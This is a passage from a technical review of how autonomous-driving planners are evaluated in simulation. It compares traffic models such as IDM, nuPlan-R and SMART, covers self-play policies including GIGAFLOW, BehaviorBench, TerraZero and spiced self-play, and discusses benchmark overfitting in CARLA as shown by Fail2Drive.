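where $d$ is its distance from the tested vehicle, $v_{\text{rel}}$ its relative speed, $\Delta\theta$ the difference in heading, $d_0$ a distance scale and the $w$'s fixed weights. The $k$ vehicles with the highest scores follow the learned model and the others replay their recordings. A car that crosses the tested vehicle's path gets a high score. A car right behind it at the same speed gets points only for being close.

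The new traffic changed the ranking on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.19 in IDM traffic to 67.33, while PlanTF's rose from 60.34 to 73.41 and Diffusion-Planner's from 68.83 to 75.70. Peng and colleagues concluded that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic and that nuPlan-R tests planners more fairly.

Their other results support this less clearly. On Test14-random, which samples the same 14 scene types at random, PDM-Closed lost only about a point (91.64 to 90.62) and stayed ahead of every learned planner. RasterModel, a learned planner that works from bird's-eye images, scored lower on both sets. Test14-hard is also poorly suited to comparing other planners with PDM-Closed, because its creators ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each type and kept the 20 with the lowest scores. That selection favors planners with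 different weaknesses.

The traffic model in nuPlan-R also resembles some of the planners. Diffusion-Planner, for example, uses the same type of network, a diffusion transformer. It may do well in nuPlan-R partly because the simulated drivers move as it does, just as IDM planners may have an advantage in IDM traffic. Peng and colleagues also used Diffusion-Planner to drive the tested vehicle when they measured how realistic their traffic was, so it is unclear how realistic the traffic is around PDM-Closed, which drives differently.

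Log replay may explain even more. Peng and colleagues do not report $k$, but in a busy scene most vehicles probably still replay their recordings. The recorded human drive gained more than any planner, rising from 68.80 to 85.85 on the hard set. A recording can't react, so its score can rise only if the other cars are closer to where they really were. Planners that imitate human drivers stay near the recorded path and would benefit in the same way.

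Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues report scores for plain log replay that fit this explanation. On Test14-random, PDM-Closed gets 90.05, PlanTF 85.62 and Diffusion-Planner 89.19 in log replay, and each planner's nuPlan-R score is within a point of its log-replay score. By this measure nuPlan-R behaves much like log replay, either because most of its cars are replaying or because the learned ones imitate the recordings well.

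### A different learned model, and a different ranking

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 planners in traffic controlled by the learned model SMART instead of IDM. On Val14, nearly all the planners scored lower than in IDM traffic. Those that learned by imitation lost the most, 5 points on average, compared with 2 for rule-based planners.

The table compares scores on Test14-hard in four kinds of traffic. The IDM and nuPlan-R scores are from Peng and colleagues. The score for the human drive with SMART is from Hagedorn and colleagues, and the rest are from Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues.

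| | Log replay | IDM | nuPlan-R | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65.08 | 75.19 | 67.33 | 73.99 |
| PlanTF | 69.70 | 60.34 | 73.41 | 57.50 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 75.99 | 68.83 | 75.70 | 63.09 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 68.80 | 85.85 | 64 |

Of the three planners, PDM-Closed ranks last in log replay and in nuPlan-R, but first with IDM and with SMART. So two learned traffic models, each meant to be more realistic than IDM, put different planners first in hard scenes. This is good evidence that a ranking can depend on the traffic model, but much weaker evidence that PDM-Closed in particular overfits to IDM, because its score drops only about a point when SMART replaces IDM. Tests on real roads could show which ranking is right, but none of these studies includes any.

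The best planner in SMART traffic was CaRL, which learned by trial and error in nuPlan with IDM cars. It scored 90 on Val14 and 82 on the hard set, 3 points lower on each than with IDM. In interPlan's ten lane changes in heavy traffic, its score fell from 66 with IDM to 29 with SMART. Hagedorn and colleagues see this as a sign that CaRL depends on the traffic it trained with. But PlanTF, which learned from recordings, also fell in the same scenes, from 74 to 42, and the researchers call such lane changes nearly impossible. In medium traffic, CaRL did better with SMART than with IDM.

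### BIBeR and a filter made for IDM traffic

*Driving is a Game* introduces a planner called BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response), which takes into account that other drivers may respond to it. BIBeR starts with 128 possible paths for the tested vehicle, including lane changes, and five predicted paths for each nearby vehicle. It then adjusts the weight $w$ of each path over ten rounds:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,e^{cR}$$

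The reward $R$ is lower if the path collides with or comes too close to the likely paths of other vehicles. For the tested vehicle, $R$ also increases with progress and comfort. Through these rounds, BIBeR can predict that a car in the next lane will probably slow down if the tested vehicle moves over. The confidence $c$ limits how much BIBeR relies on this prediction. If another driver's actual movements match the original prediction better than the adjusted one, $c$ falls and BIBeR drives more cautiously, which should help with an inattentive driver.

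Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues also built a version that first discards every path that would be unsafe if all other vehicles kept a constant speed. They added this filter to compensate partly for the unrealistic behaviour of IDM cars, then tested both versions in IDM and SMART traffic:

| Traffic | Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | PDM-Closed | 92.12 | 75.19 | 61.55 |
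| IDM | BIBeR | 89.79 | 79.57 | 81.17 |
| IDM | BIBeR with filter | 92.75 | 83.00 | 84.53 |
| SMART | PDM-Closed | 89.14 | 73.99 | 54.06 |
| SMART | BIBeR | 87.36 | 75.72 | 70.03 |
| SMART | BIBeR with filter | 89.57 | 76.25 | 66.04 |

In SMART traffic, BIBeR without the filter beats PDM-Closed by 16 points in lane changes and by less than 2 on the hard set, but scores slightly lower on Val14. Reasoning about other drivers' responses helps mainly where the tested vehicle has to negotiate for space.

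For lane changes, the filter raises the score by 3.4 points in IDM traffic and lowers it by 4.0 in SMART traffic. A team that chose between the two versions by their IDM scores would keep the filter even though SMART scores favor dropping it, which would be overfitting through selection. The evidence is weak, however, because there are only 30 lane-change scenes and each can shift the average by up to 3.3 points. On the other two sets, the filter helps in both kinds of traffic.

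### How researchers measure realism

If rankings depend on the traffic model, it seems natural to choose the most realistic one. The usual measure comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models. Each model receives the beginning of a recorded scene and simulates 32 ways in which it might continue. The challenge compares these with the recording on nine measures:

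- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision
- distance to the road edge and departures from the road

For each measure, it calculates how probable the recorded value is, given the spread of values in the 32 simulations. The realism score is a weighted average of the results.

In the figures that Hagedorn and colleagues collected, IDM scores 0.62 overall and SMART 0.76. They tie on speed and acceleration, at 0.48. SMART is somewhat better at interactions (0.80 against 0.72) and far better at keeping to the mapped road (0.86 against 0.56). The gap in overall scores is therefore larger than the gap in how realistically the simulated drivers respond to one another, which matters most when the tested vehicle tries to merge.

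A high score depends mainly on getting common behaviour right. Suppose that one recorded driver in a thousand brakes far too late, and that we score traffic models by the geometric mean of the probabilities they assign to what each driver did. A model with exactly the right share of late brakers gets 0.992. A model with a tenth as many gets 0.991, so leaving out nearly all the dangerous drivers barely lowers its score. A simulator built for safety tests, in which half the drivers brake late, gets 0.500. The developer could use importance sampling to correct for that excess when calculating the planner's failure rate, but this simulator would still have the lowest realism score of the three.

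Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART in a way that makes its simulated drivers even more typical than you would expect from its score. To make their tests repeatable, they had each vehicle take the most probable movement at every step, so a driver with a one percent chance of doing something odd never does it.

Another limitation of the score is that, in the challenge, a traffic model also controls the tested vehicle. *Beyond Simulation*, published in August 2025, compares 4,393 scenes run this way with the same scenes run with the tested vehicle repeating its recorded drive. In one scene, the tested vehicle stopped for a yellow light, as it had in the recording, and the simulated car behind drove into it. When the model controlled both cars, the front one drove through the junction. A policy trained in such traffic could learn not to stop at yellow lights.

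The study counted a model as confused when losing control of the tested vehicle lowered its realism by more than 0.05:

| Traffic model | Realism score | Scenes with confusion |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scores higher than TrafficBots on the usual measure of realism but has twice the rate of confusion. SMART has the highest score and almost no confusion, so a realistic model isn't necessarily bad for tests, but the score doesn't show which models are prone to confusion. The researchers attribute the difference to training, because TrafficBots and GUMP trained on simulations in which they controlled every road user, while SMART learned to predict the next movement from recordings.

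They also retrained TrafficBots with a random tenth of the vehicles following their recordings, which reduced confusion from 16.7 to 7.2 percent of scenes. Its realism score fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655, so a developer who chose traffic models by that score alone would have rejected the retrained version. The test was mild, because the tested vehicle always repeated an ordinary human drive. A planner that brakes or merges in ways people don't could cause confusion more often, including in SMART's traffic.

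## Policies trained only against copies of themselves

In self-play, a driving policy learns by trial and error among copies of itself. Like TrafficBots and GUMP, it can come to depend on traffic that it controls. Self-play doesn't require anyone to write a traffic model or record human drivers, and the traffic improves as the policy does. Programs trained by self-play now play chess and Go better than any person.

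Chess suits self-play because one side's gain is the other's loss. A program that can match a copy of itself playing to win is unlikely to lose to a weaker opponent. Drivers compete for space, but they also have to coordinate, and there is often more than one way to do that.

### How copies settle on a convention

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow street. Each swerves to its own left or its own right, and they pass safely if both choose the same side. If a policy swerves right with probability $p$, two copies of it pass safely with probability

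$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as $p$ approaches either 0 or 1. Training therefore pushes $p$ towards whichever end is nearer. Among people who swerve right 99 percent of the time, a policy with $p = 1$ passes safely in 99 percent of meetings and a policy with $p = 0$ in 1 percent. A developer can't tell from the self-play score which policy training has produced, because both score 1.

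Real traffic has many conventions of this kind, such as who goes first at a merge and how small a gap is acceptable. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call the results of pure self-play effective but "alien". A policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They point to similar failures in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy, where programs developed conventions that worked between copies but not with human partners.

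### BehaviorBench

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, which they published in May 2026, to measure how well a self-play policy drives in traffic that it did not train with. Its scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. The researchers drew 1,000 scenes at random and chose another 1,000 for their difficulty, using the score

$$S = \lambda \sum_i w_i \min\!\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\, 1\right)$$

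Each $c_i$ measures something that makes a scene hard, and $\tau_i$ is the level above which more of it adds nothing to the score. The largest weights $w_i$ go to the number of road users whose recorded paths cross that of the tested vehicle (0.30) and to the time the tested vehicle spends less than three seconds from a collision (0.20). The factor $\lambda$ halves the score if the vehicle can reach its goal without turning or changing lanes.

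In every scene, a planner drives the tested vehicle, and the other cars are controlled in one of eight ways. Four are IDM, the learned model SMART, log replay and copies of the self-play policy. Three more are aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, all produced by a single network with an adjustable driving style, and the last is a mixture of those three styles. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on how well it lines up with its lane, how close it stays to the centre and how comfortable the ride is.

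The self-play policy trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to about 300 years of driving, in roughly 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Its reward depended only on whether it collided, left the road or reached the goal. The table shows its results on the 1,000 interactive scenes.

| Traffic | Score | At-fault collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 59.53 | 0.5% | 96.9% |
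| Aggressive | 58.44 | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Normal | 54.05 | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Mixture of styles | 51.46 | 3.1% | 86.8% |
| SMART | 48.50 | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| IDM | 46.69 | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Cautious | 44.34 | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Log replay | 38.81 | 21.2% | 63.7% |

More training did not close the gap. The researchers saved the policy at intervals during the 100 billion steps and tested each version. Collisions with copies stayed near zero, while collisions with IDM cars remained about ten times as common (eight times in the final figures above) and did not fall steadily. A more detailed reward that included comfort and lane keeping widened the gap.

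The policy also had far more trouble with cautious drivers than with aggressive ones, so a developer who added only aggressive drivers to a test would have found almost nothing wrong. Its copies have learned to reach their goals quickly, so aggressive drivers probably resemble them, while cautious ones hesitate where a copy would go. Slow, hesitant cars may also just be harder to get past. When SMART drove the tested vehicle, its collision rate was also much higher in cautious traffic (15.3 percent) than in aggressive traffic (1.7 percent).

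### Familiar traffic or easier traffic

The same doubt applies to the comparison with IDM. If self-play traffic is simply easier to drive in, other planners should do better in it too, and they do:

| Planner | Score, IDM traffic | Score, self-play traffic | At-fault collisions, IDM | At-fault collisions, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.05 | 20.52 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| PDM-Closed | 23.99 | 29.06 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
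| SMART | 27.72 | 33.29 | 14.3% | 3.5% |
| Self-play policy | 46.69 | 59.53 | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The three planners that had never encountered self-play traffic gain 5 to 6 points in it, while the self-play policy gains 13. SMART's collision rate falls to a quarter and the self-play policy's to an eighth. SMART's drop may be because cars trained by self-play are good at getting out of the way. The self-play policy therefore seems to depend on its training traffic, but less than a factor of eight or ten would suggest.

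Even in IDM traffic, the self-play policy has the highest score of the four. It reaches its goal in 80 percent of the interactive scenes, compared with 25 percent for PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that never changes lanes. It also causes more than twice as many collisions as PDM-Closed. The score doesn't show this difference because a planner gets zero whether it crashes or waits too long.

The 21.2 percent in log replay is hard to interpret because replayed cars can't react and BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs. A replayed car may cross a junction on a light that was green in the recording, while the tested vehicle gets no signal that its own light was red. PDM-Closed was tested under the same conditions and caused collisions in only 3.1 percent of the scenes, so the self-play policy's driving must account for some of its rate. The replayed pedestrians and cyclists are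 the same in all eight kinds of traffic, so they are unlikely to explain the differences between the rows.

Distelzweig and colleagues also tried a hybrid planner as a safeguard. PDM-Closed drives, and the self-play policy takes over only when all 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals score zero. This cut the rate of at-fault collisions with IDM cars from 4.0 to 0.5 percent, but the rate in log replay was still 14.6 percent. Other researchers have tried to improve the policy itself by varying the drivers it trains with or adding some human data.

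### GIGAFLOW and random preferences

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, kept every vehicle under the control of one network but gave the simulated drivers different preferences. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, each driver draws a set of random numbers $c$ at the start of an episode. In simplified form, these numbers weight the parts $r_k$ of its reward:

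$$R_c = \sum_k c_k\, r_k$$

In reward conditioning, the network takes $c$ and the driver's observation $o$ as inputs and outputs the probability $\pi(a \mid o, c)$ of each action $a$. Over many episodes, it learns how to act for any set of preferences within the range. Developers can then set $c$ to get a cautious or an aggressive driver without retraining, which is how BehaviorBench produces its three driving styles.

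In GIGAFLOW, reaching a goal earns 1 point. A collision deducts $\alpha + 0.1v$ points, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. A crash at 10 m/s therefore deducts between 1 and 4 points, depending on the driver. Running a red light deducts between 0 and 1 point, so some drivers lose almost nothing by doing it. A very small number of drivers are willing to drive against traffic. No driver can observe another's reward values, so the policy can't rely on the car ahead having the same ones.

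Random preferences alone would not lead drivers to pick the right side of the narrow street. GIGAFLOW builds in some human conventions by rewarding drivers for following the direction of their lane. It also varies vehicle size, the response to steering and throttle, and the timing of traffic lights, and it switches some of the lights off.

The full training run simulated 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Renting the computing would cost less than $8,000, at the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres.

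They then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks:

- On three sets of routes in CARLA, it scored 93, 99 and 92, compared with 90, 92 and 83 for the best rule-based driver they ran.
- On nuPlan's Val14 scenes, it scored 93.8, ahead of 92.1 for PDM-Hybrid.
- In Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings, it had a collision in 0.43 percent of 44,097 scenes. The best earlier learned policy in the comparison had one in 4.59 percent.

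The researchers watched all 15 collisions in nuPlan and all 187 in Waymax. They blamed the policy for none of the nuPlan collisions, where most of the scenes began in an invalid state or contained sensor errors, and for five of the Waymax collisions. They assigned blame using their own judgement rather than a benchmark's rule, but they published the videos.

These results are much better than those of the BehaviorBench policy, which scored only 67 on Val14 even though it had trained on nuPlan's maps. But GIGAFLOW's policy had trained on stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's own maps, so the benchmarks were not entirely new to it. The other cars in all three benchmarks also follow hand-written rules, which in nuPlan and Waymax are versions of IDM. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the policy as driving "amidst human drivers", but the scenes mainly use human data for where the cars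 start and, in Waymax, the paths they follow. The scores are good evidence that a self-play policy can learn to handle IDM traffic without training in it, but much weaker evidence that it can handle human drivers.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from variety. GIGAFLOW's policy trained for a trillion steps, and BehaviorBench's for 100 billion. GIGAFLOW's developers report that many of the harder skills, such as merging three streams of traffic into one, became reliable only after 100 billion steps.

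Simulated drivers in GIGAFLOW average 3 million kilometres between incidents. The researchers compare this with 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. But the simulated figure comes from copies of one policy driving among each other, all with preferences set for safety. The BehaviorBench policy also had almost no collisions under those conditions.

### TerraZero adds other road users

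*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a July report from the simulation company Applied Intuition, combines random preferences with road users that the policy does not control. Some cars in the training scenes follow IDM in a default, assertive or cautious mode and may switch modes partway through. Others use a planner similar to PDM-Closed. The scenes also contain roadworks, parked cars, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. These additions are meant to stop the policy from relying on how its copies behave.

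TerraZero's policy scored 94.19 on Val14, slightly above GIGAFLOW's. On the 80 unusual scenes of interPlan, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner and about 42 for both PDM-Closed and the BehaviorBench policy. The policy uses a small network and has no rule-based planner to fall back on.

This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar traffic than GIGAFLOW's, because the policy was both trained and tested on nuPlan's maps with IDM cars. Wu and colleagues attribute the interPlan score to training scenes that resemble those in the test. They also chose the policy's preference settings separately for each benchmark, though they did not retrain it. Deliberately training on hard cases is sensible, but a developer needs a different test to find out how the policy handles cases that nobody thought of.

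TerraZero's jaywalkers walk straight across the road until they reach the far side, so the policy gets no practice with a pedestrian who turns back, which is the danger Koopman raised in the Cruise case.

Wu and colleagues have better evidence about maps. They trained separate policies on different sets of maps and tested each on the others. A policy trained only in American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where people drive on the left, while a policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Training on five synthetic towns from CARLA worked nearly as well as training on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. Varied self-play therefore seems to prevent overfitting to a particular road network, though its effect on overfitting to other drivers remains uncertain.

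### An attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach at the University of Tartu in Estonia, aiming to eventually drive a real car in the city. They trained two policies with random preferences on a detailed map of Tartu. On the three sets of CARLA routes, the better policy on each set scored 30, 27 and 23, while GIGAFLOW's scored 93, 99 and 92.

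The two policies trained on 630 and 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500, and their networks were about a tenth of the size. But Sisask and colleagues traced many of the lost points to differences between the two simulators' rules. They had not rewarded the policies for stopping at stop signs, because their map combines stop signs with the much more common yield signs. In 62 percent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, there was nobody to give way to. In 14 percent, the car drove on and created a danger.

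One policy clearly overfitted to the way its training simulator represents red lights. In that simulator, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the junction, and the policy loses points for touching it. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and continue through the junction. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations examined. Most of the rest happened because CARLA penalises a car that is still entering the junction when the light changes, even if it has already crossed the line.

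The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied each training car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 percent, without including the variation in the policy's inputs.

Collisions were a smaller part of the problem. One of the two policies collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as often as GIGAFLOW's did, so the low scores are weak evidence against using varied preferences to prepare a policy for other drivers. They show that a policy can train among thousands of different drivers and still exploit a badly drawn stop line, because the line is the same for all of them.

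### A pinch of human data

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues described a different method, which they call spiced self-play. They kept a simple reward of 1 point for reaching the goal and -1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a small amount of recorded driving.

It has two stages. The researchers begin by training a network to imitate the recordings, which gives them a rough model of what a human driver would do, called the anchor. They freeze the anchor and then train a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from it. If $\tau(a \mid o)$ is the probability the anchor gives to action $a$ and $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the policy's, training minimises

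$$L = L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_o\!\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\, \ln\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right]$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose that at a junction the anchor waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. For a policy that waits with probability 0.8, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2)$, or about 0.04, and for one that waits with probability 0.1, it is 1.76. The self-play reward can still outweigh the penalty when following the anchor would lead to a crash, but where several conventions are equally safe, the penalty pushes the policy towards the human one.

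The average over $o$ uses the situations the policy itself gets into, rather than those in the recordings, so the anchor can still correct the policy after it has drifted away from anything a human driver did.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 random scenes that they had kept out of training:

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Collisions among copies |
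|---|---|---|
| none | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The last three rows in the middle column differ by no more than the margin of error, so the first half hour of driving data provides most of the benefit. Imitation without self-play needs far more data. A SMART model trained on 30 minutes of driving caused collisions in 12.5 percent of scenes, and one trained on 52 days still caused them in 1.6 percent.

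The remaining collisions were also milder. Without human data, 23.3 percent of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, which makes serious injury much more likely, compared with 2.0 percent with human data. This is partly because self-play policies rush, since reinforcement learning normally gives less weight to later rewards. The policy trained without human data finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, often by squeezing through narrow gaps, while the one trained with human data took 6.4 seconds.

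As in BehaviorBench, the replayed humans can't react, so these tests measure whether the policy stays out of the way of ordinary driving, but not whether it can negotiate with a person. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. The absolute rates also depend heavily on test details. BehaviorBench's policy, which trained in a version of the same simulator, had an at-fault rate of 9.5 percent in replayed traffic on random scenes from the same dataset, more than four times the 2.1 percent here. The two studies penalised collisions differently in training and used different rules for fault.

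Another result in the study shows why a low collision rate in replay isn't enough. The researchers also trained policies among replayed humans, without copies. These policies had the lowest at-fault collision rate in replay, 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but their rate in self-play traffic was 0.8 to 1.2 percent. They had adapted to cars that never respond, just as self-play policies adapt to copies. A developer who looked only at replay would have chosen them over the spiced policies.

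SPACeR, an earlier method by Chang and colleagues, uses a similar penalty, but its anchor is a large traffic model trained on the whole Waymo dataset of about 500,000 scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues note that running this anchor took a lot of computing power, which limited SPACeR to a billion training steps, compared with 20 billion for their own method. SPACeR also replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, so it is hard to tell how much of its human-like behaviour comes from the anchor.

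### What each remedy covers

Randomizing the copies' preferences varies the drivers the policy meets. This can produce behavior that rarely appears in recordings, such as driving the wrong way, but the resulting mix of drivers may not resemble real traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues consider the method highly effective, but point out that it replaces the problem of designing a reward with that of choosing good ranges for the random values.

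Human data changes how the policy itself drives, and helps with pace, following distance and giving way, where ordinary drivers largely agree. But because every copy is anchored to the same data, the training traffic probably becomes more uniform, and the policy gets less practice with strange drivers. The examples are also unusually tame. Cornelisse and colleagues took them only from the vehicle that made each recording, a Waymo car, and it's unlikely that anyone drunk or on the phone was at the wheel.

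Variety can make simulated cars about as realistic as human data does, by the usual realism score. Wu and colleagues report 0.740 for TerraZero, which relies on variety, and 0.741 for SPACeR, which uses human data, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play. For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR scores higher, at 0.729 compared with TerraZero's 0.688. People on foot follow fewer written rules than drivers, so a designer may find it harder to guess the right rewards for them.

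The two remedies can be combined. A policy could train among drivers with random preferences while a weak penalty keeps its own driving close to human habits. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also suggest combining self-play with recorded driving. Neither combination would necessarily prepare the policy for a driver who isn't watching the road.

### Preferences cannot make a driver look away

A GIGAFLOW driver chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid o_t, c)$, where $o_t$ is what it observes at time $t$ and $c$ affects what it tries to achieve. A distracted driver may have ordinary preferences but acts on an old view of the road, more like $\pi(a \mid o_{t-k}, c)$, where $k$ is the time since the driver last looked. No value of $c$ introduces this delay, or an impaired driver's errors in perception and steering.

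Extreme preferences can produce behaviour that looks like distraction. In the Tartu simulator, a driver whose collision penalty is close to zero largely ignores other cars and concentrates on staying in its lane. For a moment, it may be indistinguishable from someone reading a message. But it has driven that way since the episode began, so its earlier behaviour may give the policy some warning. A distracted driver can keep a normal distance for a minute, fail to notice that the traffic has stopped, then look up and brake as hard as possible. A policy that has learned to recognise reckless drivers would detect nothing unusual until it was too late.

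GIGAFLOW's developers added inattention separately, so they evidently did not expect random preferences to cover it. Up to 5 percent of the simulated drivers occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason. The affected drivers have no information about their own lapses, so their behaviour beforehand gives no warning. The developers also left these drivers' experience out of the training data, so that the policy would learn to cope with inattention without learning to drive inattentively.

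This is a much closer match to distraction than any setting of the reward, but it is still crude. The simulated driver loses sight of every vehicle at once, whereas a real distracted driver may notice a lorry and miss a cyclist. The 5 and 10 percent are upper limits that the designers chose for training, not estimates of how often people behave this way. GIGAFLOW does even less to represent impairment. It adds some noise to what all drivers observe and to how all vehicles move, so no group of drivers sees worse or steers less steadily than the rest.

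TerraZero has an optional setting that adds errors to a driver's observations and randomly removes other road users from them. Wu and colleagues intended it for experiments with faulty sensors and leave it off by default. None of BehaviorBench's eight kinds of traffic simulates a distracted or impaired driver. The IDM cars in nuPlan and Waymax don't simulate inattention either, so GIGAFLOW's high scores there can't show whether its inattentive 5 percent made the policy safer.

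## CARLA and results that depend on the simulator itself

The Tartu policy learned to drive around the end of a red light's stop line because of a flaw in its training simulator, and it lost points for this in CARLA. When a model is both trained and tested in CARLA, the test doesn't reveal that the model has learned to rely on a flaw in CARLA itself.

CARLA dates from 2017 and runs on a game engine. It provides the camera images and lidar (distances measured by laser) that nuPlan leaves out, so researchers can test a whole driving system, from the image to the steering command. A test route runs through one of CARLA's towns and usually includes a scripted scene, such as a parked car blocking part of the lane or the car ahead braking hard. The script places the objects and starts the event as the tested vehicle approaches.

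### How a model can memorise CARLA

The usual CARLA benchmarks test models on the same kinds of scripted scenes they trained on, with the same small set of cars, cones and pedestrians. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) describes several patterns that a model could learn from these scripts. The parked car is always in the same position. Pedestrians appear only where they matter to the scene. A vehicle that takes the tested vehicle's right of way is always an emergency vehicle.

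A model that has learned to change lanes whenever it detects a construction sign will score as well as one that checks whether the lane is free. Testing both in an unfamiliar town won't reveal the difference, because that town uses the same scripts as the towns used in training.

### Fail2Drive and its paired routes

Fail2Drive, which appeared in April 2026, consists of 100 pairs of CARLA routes, about 219 metres long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same roads, starting point, traffic and goal. One contains an ordinary CARLA scene, or no scene, and the other has a single change. The changes fall into 17 new classes of scene, and the rules forbid training on any of them.

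Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models and a rule-based expert three times on every route. The table gives the share of routes that each completed successfully.

| Model | Input | Ordinary route | Changed route | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
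| SimLingo | camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | exact positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

On the changed routes, the learned models' success rate fell by 22.8 percent on average, from about 63 percent to 48 percent. PlanT 2.0 fell the most, and image-recognition errors can't explain its drop because it gets the position of every object directly from the simulator. It was the best learned model on the ordinary routes, but TransFuser++ did better on the changed ones.

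The researchers also combine the success rate $S$ with CARLA's driving score $D$, which drops when the vehicle breaks a rule or hits something:

$$H = \frac{2DS}{D+S}$$

The expert lost 1.7 percent on this combined score, so the changed routes were solvable. This is weak evidence about whether hand-written rules generalise better than learning, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenes.

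The size of the fall depended on what the new scene required. These are the averages for the four strongest learned models, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0:

| What the scene requires | Example | Fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something irrelevant | roadworks in the opposite lane | 4% |
| Slowing or stopping for an unfamiliar sight | an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7% |
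| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | a parked car stands at an odd angle | 34% |
| Behaviour that training rarely showed | trucks block the entire road | 53.6% |

### Pedestrians walking in the road

In one of the pairs with new behaviour, the original route is a plain drive along a road. SimLingo, which drives from a single front camera and can describe the scene in words, gets a combined score of 98.50 on such routes. On the changed route, a small group of pedestrians is walking in the lane ahead. The tested vehicle should slow down and follow them at a distance, or overtake if there is room.

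The models tend to drive too close and then collide when the pedestrians pause. SimLingo collided in 87 percent of its runs, and its score fell to 19.68. It does plan to slow down, but its description often mentions a car or cyclist that isn't there.

The routes in this pair differ in only one respect, but that difference also makes the drive harder. Even a model with plenty of practice driving behind pedestrians would probably do a little worse than on a clear road. Every class that calls for new behaviour has this problem, because its ordinary routes lack the obstacle or pedestrian. The 53.6 percent therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Results for a single class also rest on few routes, since the 100 pairs are split among 17 classes.

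### Cones, signs and emergency vehicles

Some pairs change a detail but leave the driving task the same, which makes them better evidence of memorising. At one construction site, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign instead. The obstacle still blocked the lane in both tests, so neither model had simply learned to avoid occupied space.

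SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also collided noticeably more often when an ordinary car, instead of the emergency vehicle in CARLA's script, took the tested vehicle's right of way. They had apparently learned that ordinary drivers always give way. This is the pattern a distracted or drunk driver is most likely to break, and a benchmark built from the original scripts would not have revealed that the models depended on it.

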